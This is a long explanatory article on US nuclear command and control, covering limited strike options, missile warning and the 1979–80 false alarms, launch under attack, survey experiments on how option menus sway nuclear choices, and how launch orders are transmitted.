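Miller took part in the argument and won it, so he may have made his opponents look more stubborn than they were. Many Pentagon officials had serious doubts about limited nuclear war, which they worried would escalate, upset allies or make nuclear weapons easier to use. But the record Kos assembled supports Miller's main point, because several presidents asked for much the same thing and the plans barely changed. Miller's team eventually gave Reagan truly limited options, more than a decade after Nixon's order.

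Under George H. W. Bush, Miller's team reviewed the SIOP's targets from scratch and concluded that the United States needed 3,500 strategic weapons, far fewer than it had. Bush had asked of the weapons, "What do we need them for?" The review suggests that a good part of the arsenal had been justified by a target list that civilians had never been able to inspect.

In 1997, Bill Clinton dropped the requirement that the military be ready to win a long nuclear war. The Pentagon retired the SIOP name in 2003 and now keeps a "family of plans". The best known is OPLAN 8010, STRATCOM's main plan for strategic nuclear war, whose targets and options are secret. Modern presidents probably have a wider choice than Nixon did, but outsiders cannot tell how small the smallest option is or how closely the plans follow the latest guidance.

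### Do smaller options make nuclear war less likely?

Supporters of limited options base their argument on the horror that presidents have expressed. They argue that if a president could answer one small nuclear weapon in a regional war only with an attack that killed millions, the enemy might expect no nuclear response at all. A smaller response would be easier to believe. Liang reports that Colby hopes such options could also keep escalation under control.

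Soofer and Costlow (2022), in *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy*, reject the charge that such guidance gives nuclear weapons a bigger role. They call flexible capabilities a "long-standing bipartisan approach", and presidents of both parties did ask for smaller options. But those requests do not show that smaller options would deter anyone, since presidents may simply have wanted an alternative to killing millions of people.

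Critics answer that a president who would refuse to order a massive attack might agree to a small one. The enemy would then have to decide whether to stop, possibly without being able to tell how limited the attack was. A Russian radar operator who saw one US submarine missile coming could not know whether it carried a low-yield warhead or much larger ones. Even a war that stayed limited would be hard to fight. The Pentagon's joint doctrine of April 2020 called operating in radiation from a nuclear explosion "possibly the greatest challenge" for its forces in a nuclear conflict, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Sees "Increased Potential" for Nuclear Conflict*.

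It matters a great deal whether the United States would use these options first. US officials often justify them as a response to the short-range nuclear weapons that Russia and China are building. But the Arms Control Association asks whether the United States would come to rely on threats to start a nuclear war as part of its regional defence. In August, Colby and Admiral Correll said that declared US policy would stay the same, but Liang found little in their remarks to show whether the new weapons were for starting a nuclear conflict or responding to one. Colby later told senators that the Pentagon was increasing the president's options for "deterring or responding effectively to a nuclear contingency", according to testimony published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026). That wording best fits retaliation, but it doesn't rule out first use.

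Some advocates of a larger arsenal object that a limited threat is credible only if the United States would also come out ahead in an all-out war, because an enemy that expected to do well in a bigger war would have little reason to stop. Colby seems to doubt that the United States could achieve this kind of superiority, at least against China. He said neither country can "absolutely dominate" because both have nuclear weapons.

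No two countries have ever fought a limited nuclear war, so neither supporters nor critics of limited options can point to a case in which one stopped or escalated. The argument for having some small options is fairly strong, given how many presidents recoiled from the large ones. The argument for adding more is weaker, because the United States already has some low-yield weapons, including the B61-12 bomb and the W76-2 submarine warhead. Supporters of new weapons would need to show what an enemy could get away with now but not after they arrived.

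### Building an option during a crisis

Pre-planned options cannot cover every crisis. If an enemy used one nuclear weapon against a US fleet, the president might want to strike only the base that launched it, and STRATCOM might have no option for that. Planners would then use adaptive planning, altering an existing option or building a new one during the crisis.

STRATCOM set up a study group to develop this method in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and planners could no longer be sure who the next enemy would be. They prepared options that used both nuclear and conventional weapons against generic targets and could later be adapted to a real threat. Kos writes that adapting them would take "a matter of months". That was fast enough for a danger that grew slowly, but much too slow for a sudden war. How fast STRATCOM can do it now is not public.

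Planners should be able to make some changes fairly quickly, such as dropping targets from an existing option or aiming a missile at a place whose location and strength are already in the database. The United States can retarget its land-based missiles rapidly, and software can redo the damage calculations. Dropping a target can still be complicated, because a missile may carry warheads meant for several places, and removing one weapon can change the timing of others.

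Other parts of the work are harder to speed up. A new bunker may have no vulnerability number, and a mobile missile launcher may have moved by the time a weapon arrives. Bombers need crews, weapons and a route, and an enemy may notice the preparations. Planners can also use only the weapons the country has built. The navy, for example, plans to field its new nuclear cruise missile by 2032, so planners can't include it in an option today.

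In a surprise missile attack, the president would almost certainly have to choose from the pre-planned options. Adaptive planning is more useful in a slower regional war, when advisers would also have time to ask whether a nuclear strike was needed at all.

The law of armed conflict applies both to options planned in advance and to those drawn up during a crisis. Lawyers reviewing a new option during a crisis could consider what the enemy had done, but they would have less time than in peacetime and perhaps only a rough estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill. If they advised that the strike was unlawful, planners could try a smaller weapon, a different aim point or another target. They would then have to recalculate the damage and submit the revised option for review.

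## From missile warning to the president

In a surprise attack, the first evidence would probably be the heat of long-range missile engines, which burn for roughly four to seven minutes. US satellites with infrared sensors can detect the plume about a minute after launch. The current satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, which the military began deploying in 2011 and plans to replace. As Knight-Boyle explains, the satellites send their data to ground stations, which process it and pass it straight to STRATCOM, the NMCC and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organisation in Colorado Springs.

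Warning crews at NORAD and STRATCOM then have to report how confident they are that nuclear missiles threaten North America. The most detailed public timeline comes from Bruce Blair, a nuclear researcher who was a Minuteman missile launch officer during the Cold War. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) put this report at four minutes after launch, about three minutes after detection. Crews can report no, medium or high confidence, and medium is enough for officers to start contacting the president.

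Most detections that need checking turn out to be harmless. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the warning system after a run of false alarms. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they explained that the satellites of the time compared each heat source with the known signatures of Soviet missiles, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar. Engineers could reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it might then miss a real launch.

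### Why crews compare two kinds of sensor

About ten minutes after launch, ground radars could begin to detect the missiles in mid-flight. The United States uses five such radar sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. Radars bounce radio waves off the missile or warhead, while satellites sense the heat of a burning engine. Radar tracks also help computers estimate where the warheads will land.

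The Pentagon calls the comparison "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service describes as a process that draws on two independent sources "using different physical principles". Something that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other. In 1960, for example, a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. An infrared satellite would not have registered the moon as a rocket engine, but the United States had no such satellites yet.

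Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a second sensor can add. The real error rates are secret, so the figures here are purely illustrative. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way at a given moment is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. After one alarm:

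chance of attack = (0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

So an alarm from a very good sensor means only a 9 percent chance of attack, because real attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber them. In ten million such moments, there would be 1,000 attacks and about 10,000 false alarms. The sensor would catch 990 of the attacks.

Now add a second sensor with the same error rates, whose mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first. If both give an alarm:

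chance of attack = (0.0001 × 0.99 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99

The second sensor would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. If it was in a position to detect an attack but detected nothing, the chance of an attack would fall to about 0.1 percent.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If officers in a severe crisis already put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, a single alarm from the same sensor would raise it to 91 percent. Blair worried about this effect, though he didn't put numbers on it. He wrote that leaders who expect a strike are "predisposed to believe the alarm bells".

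The sensors' errors also have to be independent. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms came from a fault that also set off the second, two alarms would mean about a 49 percent chance of attack instead of 99 percent. Any software that handled both sensors' data, including AI, could introduce such a fault.

### Who joins the call

General Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, described to Knight-Boyle a "graduated set of activities that occur from the bottom up". Duty officers and advisers try to confirm what is happening, then bring in more senior people and finally, if necessary, the president. In a massive surprise attack they would skip most of these steps, and either STRATCOM's commander or the officer in charge of the NMCC would probably bring in the president at once.

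In 1980 there were three levels of conference. Duty officers used a missile display conference to evaluate odd data. A threat assessment conference added senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and a missile attack conference would have added the president. From January 1979 through June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. There were four threat assessment conferences in that period, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

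Blair reported that officers have since notified Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama of ambiguous missile threats in real time on several occasions. The threats were ambiguous because newer missiles can change direction in flight, and crews could not predict where they would land.

Accounts differ on how the call would reach the president. Kehler and Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, described a formal procedure. Weaver said the call goes from the NMCC to the White House Military Office, whose staff connect the president to a secure line. Blair thought STRATCOM's commander might call the president's cell phone instead. Both could be right, since officers in a hurry may not follow the procedure. Blair also noted that senior advisers sometimes fail to get on the line in time, in exercises and in real events. Once the president wants to discuss strike options, the call becomes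 a nuclear decision conference.

### How many minutes the president would have

The table breaks down the flight time of a missile launched from Russian territory (roughly 30 minutes) and of one launched from a submarine near the US coast (perhaps 15). The middle column uses Blair's estimates for a president who wants to launch the US silo-based missiles before Russian warheads land. The right-hand column applies the same estimates to a 15-minute flight to show how much time would be left.

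| Step | Land-based missile (30 minutes) | Submarine missile (15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch and report confidence | 4 | 4 |
| Reach the president and advisers | 5 | 5 |
| Brief the president | 1 | 1 |
| President deliberates | 7 | 0 |
| Send the order and start launching | 5 | 5 |
| Finish launching | 5 | No time left |
| Margin before warheads land | 0 to 3 | 0 |

None of the figures for individual steps is official. Blair wrote elsewhere in the article that the president would have "roughly six minutes" to decide, and Ronald Reagan also said six. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, reportedly thought it was between three and seven. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of less than ten minutes, but that includes time to absorb the information and review the options. These numbers agree fairly well, though some of these people may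 have relied on the same briefings or on each other.

In Blair's timeline, the radars confirm the attack between 10 and 15 minutes after launch, after the president has been briefed. A president who decided quickly could therefore act on satellite data alone. Any delay in finding the president would also leave less time to decide. According to Blair, George W. Bush complained that he could not even get off the "crapper" in time.

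A submarine attack would leave the president almost no time to decide. If the missiles took 15 minutes to arrive, the president would have to choose as soon as the briefing ended, and even then the first US missiles would leave as the first Russian warheads arrived. Blair thought some submarine missiles could arrive in ten minutes. Officers might save time by skipping steps, but he concluded that such an attack could make it impossible to launch in time. Submarines could also fire low-flying cruise missiles from near the coast, and the first warning of those might be an explosion in Washington.

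Hart and Goldwater pointed out that an early submarine strike could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts. The country would then depend on the aircraft already in the air. Officers therefore have good reason to start moving aircraft before they know whether a warning is real, and they did so in several false alarms.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter, in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that a simulated attack meant for a test had got into the live warning system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Staff were using the simulation to test NORAD's computers when it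 crossed into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened.

Officers couldn't easily dismiss the attack by its appearance. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the screens showed the signatures of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, as a good simulation should. But the NMCC and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) also received some data directly from the sensors, without NORAD's processing. Within a minute, officers there noticed that something was wrong, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack.

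The officer in charge of the NMCC called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes and that no US nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Arms Control Association, however, later wrote that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's account is probably more reliable because he wrote it within two weeks and had access to the people involved, though he also wanted to reassure the president.

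The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's assessment, longer than Brown's figure for the conference. Blair also gave eight minutes for what he called the two scariest false alarms, and wrote that the crews were fired immediately because the rules allowed them three. The extra five minutes would have used up most of a president's time to deliberate.

In March 1980, a real missile launch set off an alarm. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the Soviet Union had launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, and that one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that the missiles had come down in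 Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Because the launch was real, a second kind of sensor could not have exposed the alarm as false by detecting nothing, and the officers needed to know where the missiles were going.

A failed computer chip caused the next alarms. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. The first incident, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and nobody took any action.

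At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. SAC's duty controller called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of an attack, and sent bomber crews to their planes to start the engines. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon the NMCC's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too. The NMCC's duty officer eventually called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

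Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD was slow to find its source because it had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the cause. Some bomber crews started their engines again. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) says the incident was "contained below" a threat assessment conference, meaning that no such conference was held. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, lists the incident among those that led to one. The memo is more likely to be right because it was written on the day of the incident.

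In both the November and June failures, the sensors worked properly, but the computers that handled or passed on their data introduced errors. Officers caught the errors because they could check some of the sensor data separately. If all the data had come through NORAD, both satellites and radars might have appeared to confirm the same false attack.

NORAD moved software testing to a separate $16 million site, changed the format of the test messages, and gave its own staff a display of outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the command centres now had a permanent secure phone link, so that people could override a false computer warning faster.

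Sources disagree about the date of one famous false alarm. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member who later became defense secretary, wrote that William Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979 and the Arms Control Association to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour better, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, so the details may have changed in the retelling.

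### How close did they come?

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. People had caught the computers' mistakes, and starting bomber engines did not commit anyone to an attack. But GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Both judgments are defensible. Several more people would have had to make mistakes before any missile was launched, and no president joined a conference. But the alarms came in peacetime, and Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if one had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote at the time that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials' complacency about them disturbed him.

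Hart and Goldwater also raised the opposite worry, that officers might not recognise a real attack if false data came just before it. The June alarms had left an air of confusion in the command posts even after officers knew the data was false.

### The dispute over launch under attack

If one of these warnings had lasted, Carter might have had to decide whether to launch under attack, which means firing missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands. Many authors call this launch on warning. It became practical in the early 1970s, when the United States deployed satellites that could detect a launch anywhere in the Soviet Union or China within about a minute.

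Critics of launching on warning object mainly to the pressure it puts on the president. If the president waits, the incoming attack could destroy many of the missiles in silos, and a later strike could do much less damage than planners expected. But no one can recall a missile after launch. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said the military had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process" toward launching before the first warhead arrived. In an earlier article for the Arms Control Association, Blair warned that a president "can become hostage to the protocol itself".

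Haste could also lead a president to respond badly to a real attack. A retired general told Blair that Carter, in an exercise, once reacted angrily to a simulated limited Soviet strike by ordering a massive one, which would have all but guaranteed an all-out Soviet reply. This account rests on one man's memory, but it illustrates a danger that better sensors would not remove.

Defenders reply that a president is not obliged to launch. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that US forces could withstand an initial attack and that presidents need not rely on launching while under attack. The submarines at sea would survive. The Congressional Research Service summarises the case of other defenders, who think that even in the current security environment a president and advisers would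 be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack.

They also think the option helps to prevent an attack. A Russian leader who hoped to destroy the silos would have to consider that the silos might be empty by the time the warheads arrived. Blair cites a 2019 report from a Pentagon research office that went further and argued that the risk of a rushed president overreacting has value, because it would make Russia less confident of controlling a war. If the United States relied on that risk, it would be accepting a greater danger of catastrophe in return for a deterrent effect that is very hard to measure.

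The value of surviving submarines depends largely on whether anyone could still give them an order. Blair believed that the submarines could last for months but that the command network would probably collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. If he was right, the submarines' survival is less reassuring than defenders suggest, and the threat to command posts puts as much pressure on a president to act early as the threat to silos does. Blair wanted to eliminate launch on warning and build a command system that could survive an attack. A president who gave up launch on warning before that system was built would be relying on a network that Blair expected to fail.

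The defenders are right that a president is allowed to wait, but waiting would be hard with six minutes left and a general on the line. No president has faced that decision in a real attack, so the best evidence about how one would behave comes from exercises. According to Blair, people standing in for the president in these exercises still complain that the process "jams" them into deciding too soon.

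In his 2013 guidance, Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch under attack but to keep it available. Under a proposal called "decide under attack", the president would choose a response while the missiles were in flight but order the military to carry it out at a set time later. If the warning was false, no warheads would land, and the president could cancel the order before any US missile left its silo. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the idea because of its effect on deterrence and allies' confidence.

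## How the president would choose

During a missile warning, the president would join an emergency conference call that officers had already started. Participants could discuss what the sensors had detected and how the country might respond. According to Knight-Boyle, the call would become a nuclear decision conference only when a launch order seemed likely soon or the president asked to discuss strike options. The general or admiral on duty at the NMCC would open and run the decision conference, which exists to settle on a strike, pass on the order and confirm that it came from the president. A president who asked about the options would therefore start this procedure even without having decided to strike.

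### Who would be on the line

STRATCOM's commander would probably brief the president on the options. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could add their views if the president asked. Kos expects legal advisers to take part as well. She describes a briefing on whether nuclear weapons could achieve the president's aims, and on the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal consequences. Blair allowed one minute for a briefing during a missile attack, which is little time to cover all of this.

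In the 1960s officials were unsure which civilians belonged in the discussion. General Clifton, Lyndon Johnson's military aide, considered whether the secretary of state should have a role. Johnson's naval aide, Josephson, wrote in 1965 that the national security adviser should not coordinate with the Joint Chiefs on carrying out the war plan. The National Security Archive infers that he wanted nobody between the president and the chiefs.

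Any of these advisers might be out of reach in an emergency, and the president would not have to wait for them. The president would have to hold a conference before giving an order, which is why Kos calls consultation a "de facto requirement". But the conference might include only STRATCOM's commander and the duty officer, so the procedure does not guarantee a civilian adviser or anyone inclined to argue for waiting.

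### What the president could do

The quickest choice would be an unmodified option from the black book. The president could also order only part of an option, for example by sparing one country. John F. Kennedy seems to have thought about this in early 1962, when he asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs how the war plan targeted Poland, a Soviet ally. The chairman's reply has not surfaced, but a June 1961 report estimated about 497,000 casualties in Poland if the United States launched only the forces it kept on alert, and at least 2.6 million if it launched everything.

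If no option in the book fitted, the president could ask STRATCOM for a new one. People with experience of the process told Knight-Boyle that planners could build a strike with a few weapons relatively quickly, but that in a crisis they would not have time to build one that used hundreds of weapons for entirely new aims. General Kehler said that when he commanded STRATCOM he sometimes gave his staff a scenario that was not in their guidance, to train them to react to surprise. He was thinking of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he called "a failure of imagination".

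The president could also wait, even until an incoming attack had landed. In a regional war, the president could respond with conventional forces or diplomacy. These choices don't require special codes or a page in the black book, so they are easy to leave out of a briefing about strike options.

### How presidents have prepared

Soon after Kennedy's assassination, General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief of staff, proposed an exercise to show President Johnson what intelligence he would probably have in a crisis and which decisions he would need to make. Johnson was not interested, but in 1964 he sat through a briefing by General John McPherson of the Joint Staff on the "five decisions which the President must make" to carry out the war plan. The declassified memo does not list the five decisions. McPherson also told Johnson what advice he could expect from the Joint Chiefs on each one.

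Johnson could consider that advice calmly, years before he might need it, but the chiefs had worked out at least some of their recommendations before they knew what the crisis would be.

He asked what would happen if a crisis began while he was in the air. General Earle Wheeler answered that the chiefs would reach him by radio and implied that Clifton or another military aide would help him interpret the problem. The only adviser with him might have been an officer assigned to carry papers and run the president's errands.

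Gulley had this kind of difficulty in mind when he mocked the idea of an "Answer Box". A president under attack would have to make complicated decisions about retaliation within minutes, and he could not look up the answers in the football's papers.

Practice might have helped. Jimmy Carter was the first president to try it, in a nuclear war game on 6 October 1977 that simulated a missile attack on the United States. Kos reports that he then apparently reduced the number of people on the secure calls and asked for the attack options to fit on a single sheet. Both changes would save time, but having fewer people on the calls would also leave fewer who might object. The government still keeps secret whether Carter retaliated in the game and, if so, whether he launched before the missiles landed.

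Ronald Reagan only observed some sessions of a 1982 exercise that included a nuclear exchange. His briefers told him that a Soviet surprise attack could kill 80 million Americans. Watching would have taught him what the plans involved, but not how he would decide under the pressure of a real attack.

### When presidents rejected advice

Presidents have sometimes overruled their military advisers when the stakes were high. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Joint Chiefs unanimously recommended a surprise bombing attack on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and private diplomacy instead. In 1954 some of Dwight Eisenhower's officials considered nuclear strikes in Vietnam to help the French army at Dien Bien Phu. Eisenhower told them "You boys must be crazy" and rejected the idea.

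At other times presidents relied heavily on experts. Eisenhower built his strategy of massive retaliation partly on the work of Project Solarium, expert groups he convened in 1953. Barack Obama asked his advisers for ways to make the country less dependent on nuclear weapons, and they offered several without recommending one. These included promising never to use nuclear weapons first and taking some forces off alert. His cabinet presented the options to him in 2016, reportedly too late for the administration to act on them.

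In all these cases the president had days, months or years. Kennedy's advisers could argue and change their minds. A president with six minutes might have to rely on the person giving the briefing. Kos notes that presidents usually know much less about nuclear plans than their advisers do, and that nobody knows how a nuclear war would unfold. She suggests that the adviser who sounds most certain may have the most influence in those conditions. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* similarly argues that giving one person sole authority gives "enormous and irrevocable influence" to that person's main source of information. On a decision conference, that source would probably be STRATCOM's commander, whose headquarters wrote the options.

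The wording of the briefing could also matter. One attack option that horrified Richard Nixon used 1,750 weapons. A president who heard it described only as the most limited option available would have badly misunderstood it.

### How the menu changes the answer

Psychologists and political scientists have tried to measure these effects with surveys. Many of the surveys use a scenario that Scott Sagan of Stanford and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth published in 2017, modelled on Harry Truman's choice in 1945. In it, Iran has started a war with the United States, and the president can either invade, which would probably kill 20,000 more Americans, or end the war by bombing an Iranian city. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that about 56 percent of the Americans surveyed favoured a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000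 civilians, and about 48 percent favoured one that would kill two million. In both cases, about 59 percent would have supported the president's decision to strike.

Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, used the same scenario to test how the options presented affect the choice. They recruited 2,957 American adults online in 2024, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Each person first chose between continuing a ground war that the United States was expected to win and ordering one nuclear strike. For a randomly chosen half, the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and for the other half it would kill two million. Later, everyone learned that the military had revised its plan, and chose again between the ground war and both strikes.

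| Strike offered at first | Chose a strike at first | Chose either strike from the full menu |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| Two million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Support rose by about 12 points among people who had started with the larger strike. One of them called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

Steady preferences could explain part of that rise. Someone who would accept 100,000 deaths but not two million could reject the larger strike and then choose the smaller one without changing their mind. In the other half of the sample, 31.6 percent chose the smaller strike when it was the only one on offer, so steady preferences would explain a rise from 27.6 percent to about 32 percent. The remaining eight points or so probably came from seeing the larger strike first. By the end, both halves had the same three options, and they still answered differently.

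The published figures do not support describing the result as a decoy effect, in which a clearly worse option makes another one look attractive, as Scientific American did when it reported on the research before publication. When the researchers added the larger strike to a menu that already had the smaller one, overall support for a strike hardly changed, and some people went back to the ground war once they saw the two death tolls side by side. Slovic and colleagues write that the 12-point rise was not a decoy effect, because the added option was the milder one.

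If presidents react in the same way, printing a large option next to a small one may do little harm. The greater risk would be a briefing that dwelt on the largest attack before offering a smaller one, because 497,000 casualties could look like restraint compared with 2.6 million in Poland.

How a briefer presented casualties could also change the choice. With 40,000 American troops at risk, half of those offered the smaller strike chose it. Only about 14 percent did in a version that described political tension and public opposition to the war instead of American deaths. The number of Iranian dead made little difference until at least 8,000 American lives were at stake. A briefer who began with the expected American losses might therefore get a different answer from one who began with the civilians the strike would kill, even if both gave the same figures.

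People's choices also varied with their attitudes to punishment. Those who favoured the largest number of harsh domestic policies, such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those who favoured the fewest. Republicans supported strikes much more often than Democrats overall, but the difference nearly disappeared among the most punitive members of each party. Two presidents given the same options could therefore choose differently because of their views on punishment.

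### Leaving "don't launch" off the page

In a survey experiment described in Scientific American, Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, showed some people only nuclear strikes with different death tolls and showed others an explicit option not to launch as well. More people declined to launch when they saw that option. The additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that such people want to refuse but don't have the presence of mind to ask for that option when it isn't listed.

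That may be true, but survey takers are also used to choosing from the answers they are given, and some may have assumed they weren't allowed to refuse. A president knows that refusing is allowed and is used to sending advisers away for better ideas. Scientific American gives no percentages for the experiment, so it is hard to judge how strong the effect was.

Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH), came closer to the real setting with The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation that puts the participant in the president's seat as a warning of incoming missiles arrives. They collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* reports that participants have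 15 minutes to respond and that the retaliatory strikes on offer would kill between 5 million and 45 million people.

Kütt said that the great majority of participants chose one of the three options they were offered. Most picked an "escalatory" option and very few declined to respond, according to ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a reprint of a Guardian article. They did so even though they had about twice as long to decide as Blair thought a president would have.

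CISAC's *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024), an abstract of a talk by Weiner, describes one experiment and two controlled observations. It concludes that the results cast doubt on whether a president would weigh costs and benefits as deterrence theories assume.

These accounts give no sample sizes or percentages, so they support only a rough conclusion. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of participants' actions and follow-up interviews, which other researchers could use to check that conclusion. They also took the simulation to Congress, where members of both parties and more than 30 senior staff tried it, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*.

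### Do volunteers tell us about presidents?

Volunteers differ from presidents in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Nobody dies when a volunteer picks a strike, so a survey may make people look more willing to kill than they would be in office. Presidents have also heard briefings on what nuclear weapons do, and many were horrified. Nixon later said he had considered using nuclear weapons four times, yet no president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945. Researchers who have surveyed officials disagree about how closely officials' views match the public's.

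The Iran scenario is also simpler than a real crisis. Participants were told that a strike would end the war sooner and, in most versions, prevent any further American deaths, which no honest adviser could promise. The scenario also involves no incoming missiles, so it is a better guide to how a president would decide whether to use nuclear weapons first than to how one would respond to an attack.

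Still, there is little reason to think presidents are immune to the influence of a menu. Most have had little or no practice at this decision, and they would make it under far more pressure than someone filling in a survey at home. The experiments tell us little about how often a president would order a strike, but they are good evidence that presentation can change nuclear choices.

### The case for the existing process

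Former officials who know the system dispute the idea that a president would decide alone, with only a card. According to the Congressional Research Service, General John Hyten told senators that his job as STRATCOM's commander would be to give advice. War on the Rocks' *When Should the President Use Nuclear Weapons?* describes "well-practiced procedures" meant to bring the president the best advice from lawyers, commanders and civilian leaders. In *Clarifying the Issue of Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, Trachtenberg (2021), a former Pentagon policy official, defends leaving the final choice to one person, citing the view of the country's founders that a single commander should direct a war.

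If a president had called unprompted to ask for a strike, Kehler told Knight-Boyle, he would have asked his own operations centre, "Why am I being awakened by the president asking about nuclear weapons?" He would then have wanted to know whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. If not, he would have told the president that he needed more information. Weaver likewise said, "You can't just start a nuclear war because you feel like it".

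There is also a good argument for a short menu. Carter asked for one after trying to make the decision in an exercise, and a president who spent four minutes reading a longer list would have little time left to ask questions.

The former commanders' argument is strongest for a crisis without incoming missiles, when there is time for all the questions Kehler would ask. It is weaker for a surprise attack, when those questions would use up the minutes available. Even in the slower case, they are describing what they expect experienced officers to do. Daniel Post, who used to advise on nuclear strikes at STRATCOM and worked on the 2026 survey, instead suggests in NTI's *Risky Business* requiring the president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council when a decision is not urgent.

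Changing the menu of options would be simpler. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" listed on the same page as the strikes and in the same format, along with credible non-nuclear responses. This would add only a few lines to Carter's single sheet. Those lines would not help much if the general reading out the options hurried past them, so Weiner wants the choice not to launch to get equal emphasis both aloud and on paper.

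## How an order is carried out and who could refuse it

After the president chose an option, the officer running the conference at the NMCC would ask for proof of identity, and the president would read out a code from the biscuit. The National Security Agency reportedly generates a new code every day, according to Knight-Boyle. By then, the NMCC's staff would have followed the discussion and started drafting the launch order, so they could send it soon after the codes matched.

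Officers at the National Military Command Center (NMCC) would send the order as an emergency action message, reportedly about 150 characters long. The message contains the strike plan, the launch time, and codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. If an attack had destroyed the NMCC, an airborne command post could send the message instead.

The message goes straight to the crews who would fire the weapons. If it matches the sealed codes in a crew's safe, the crew assumes the order came from the president.

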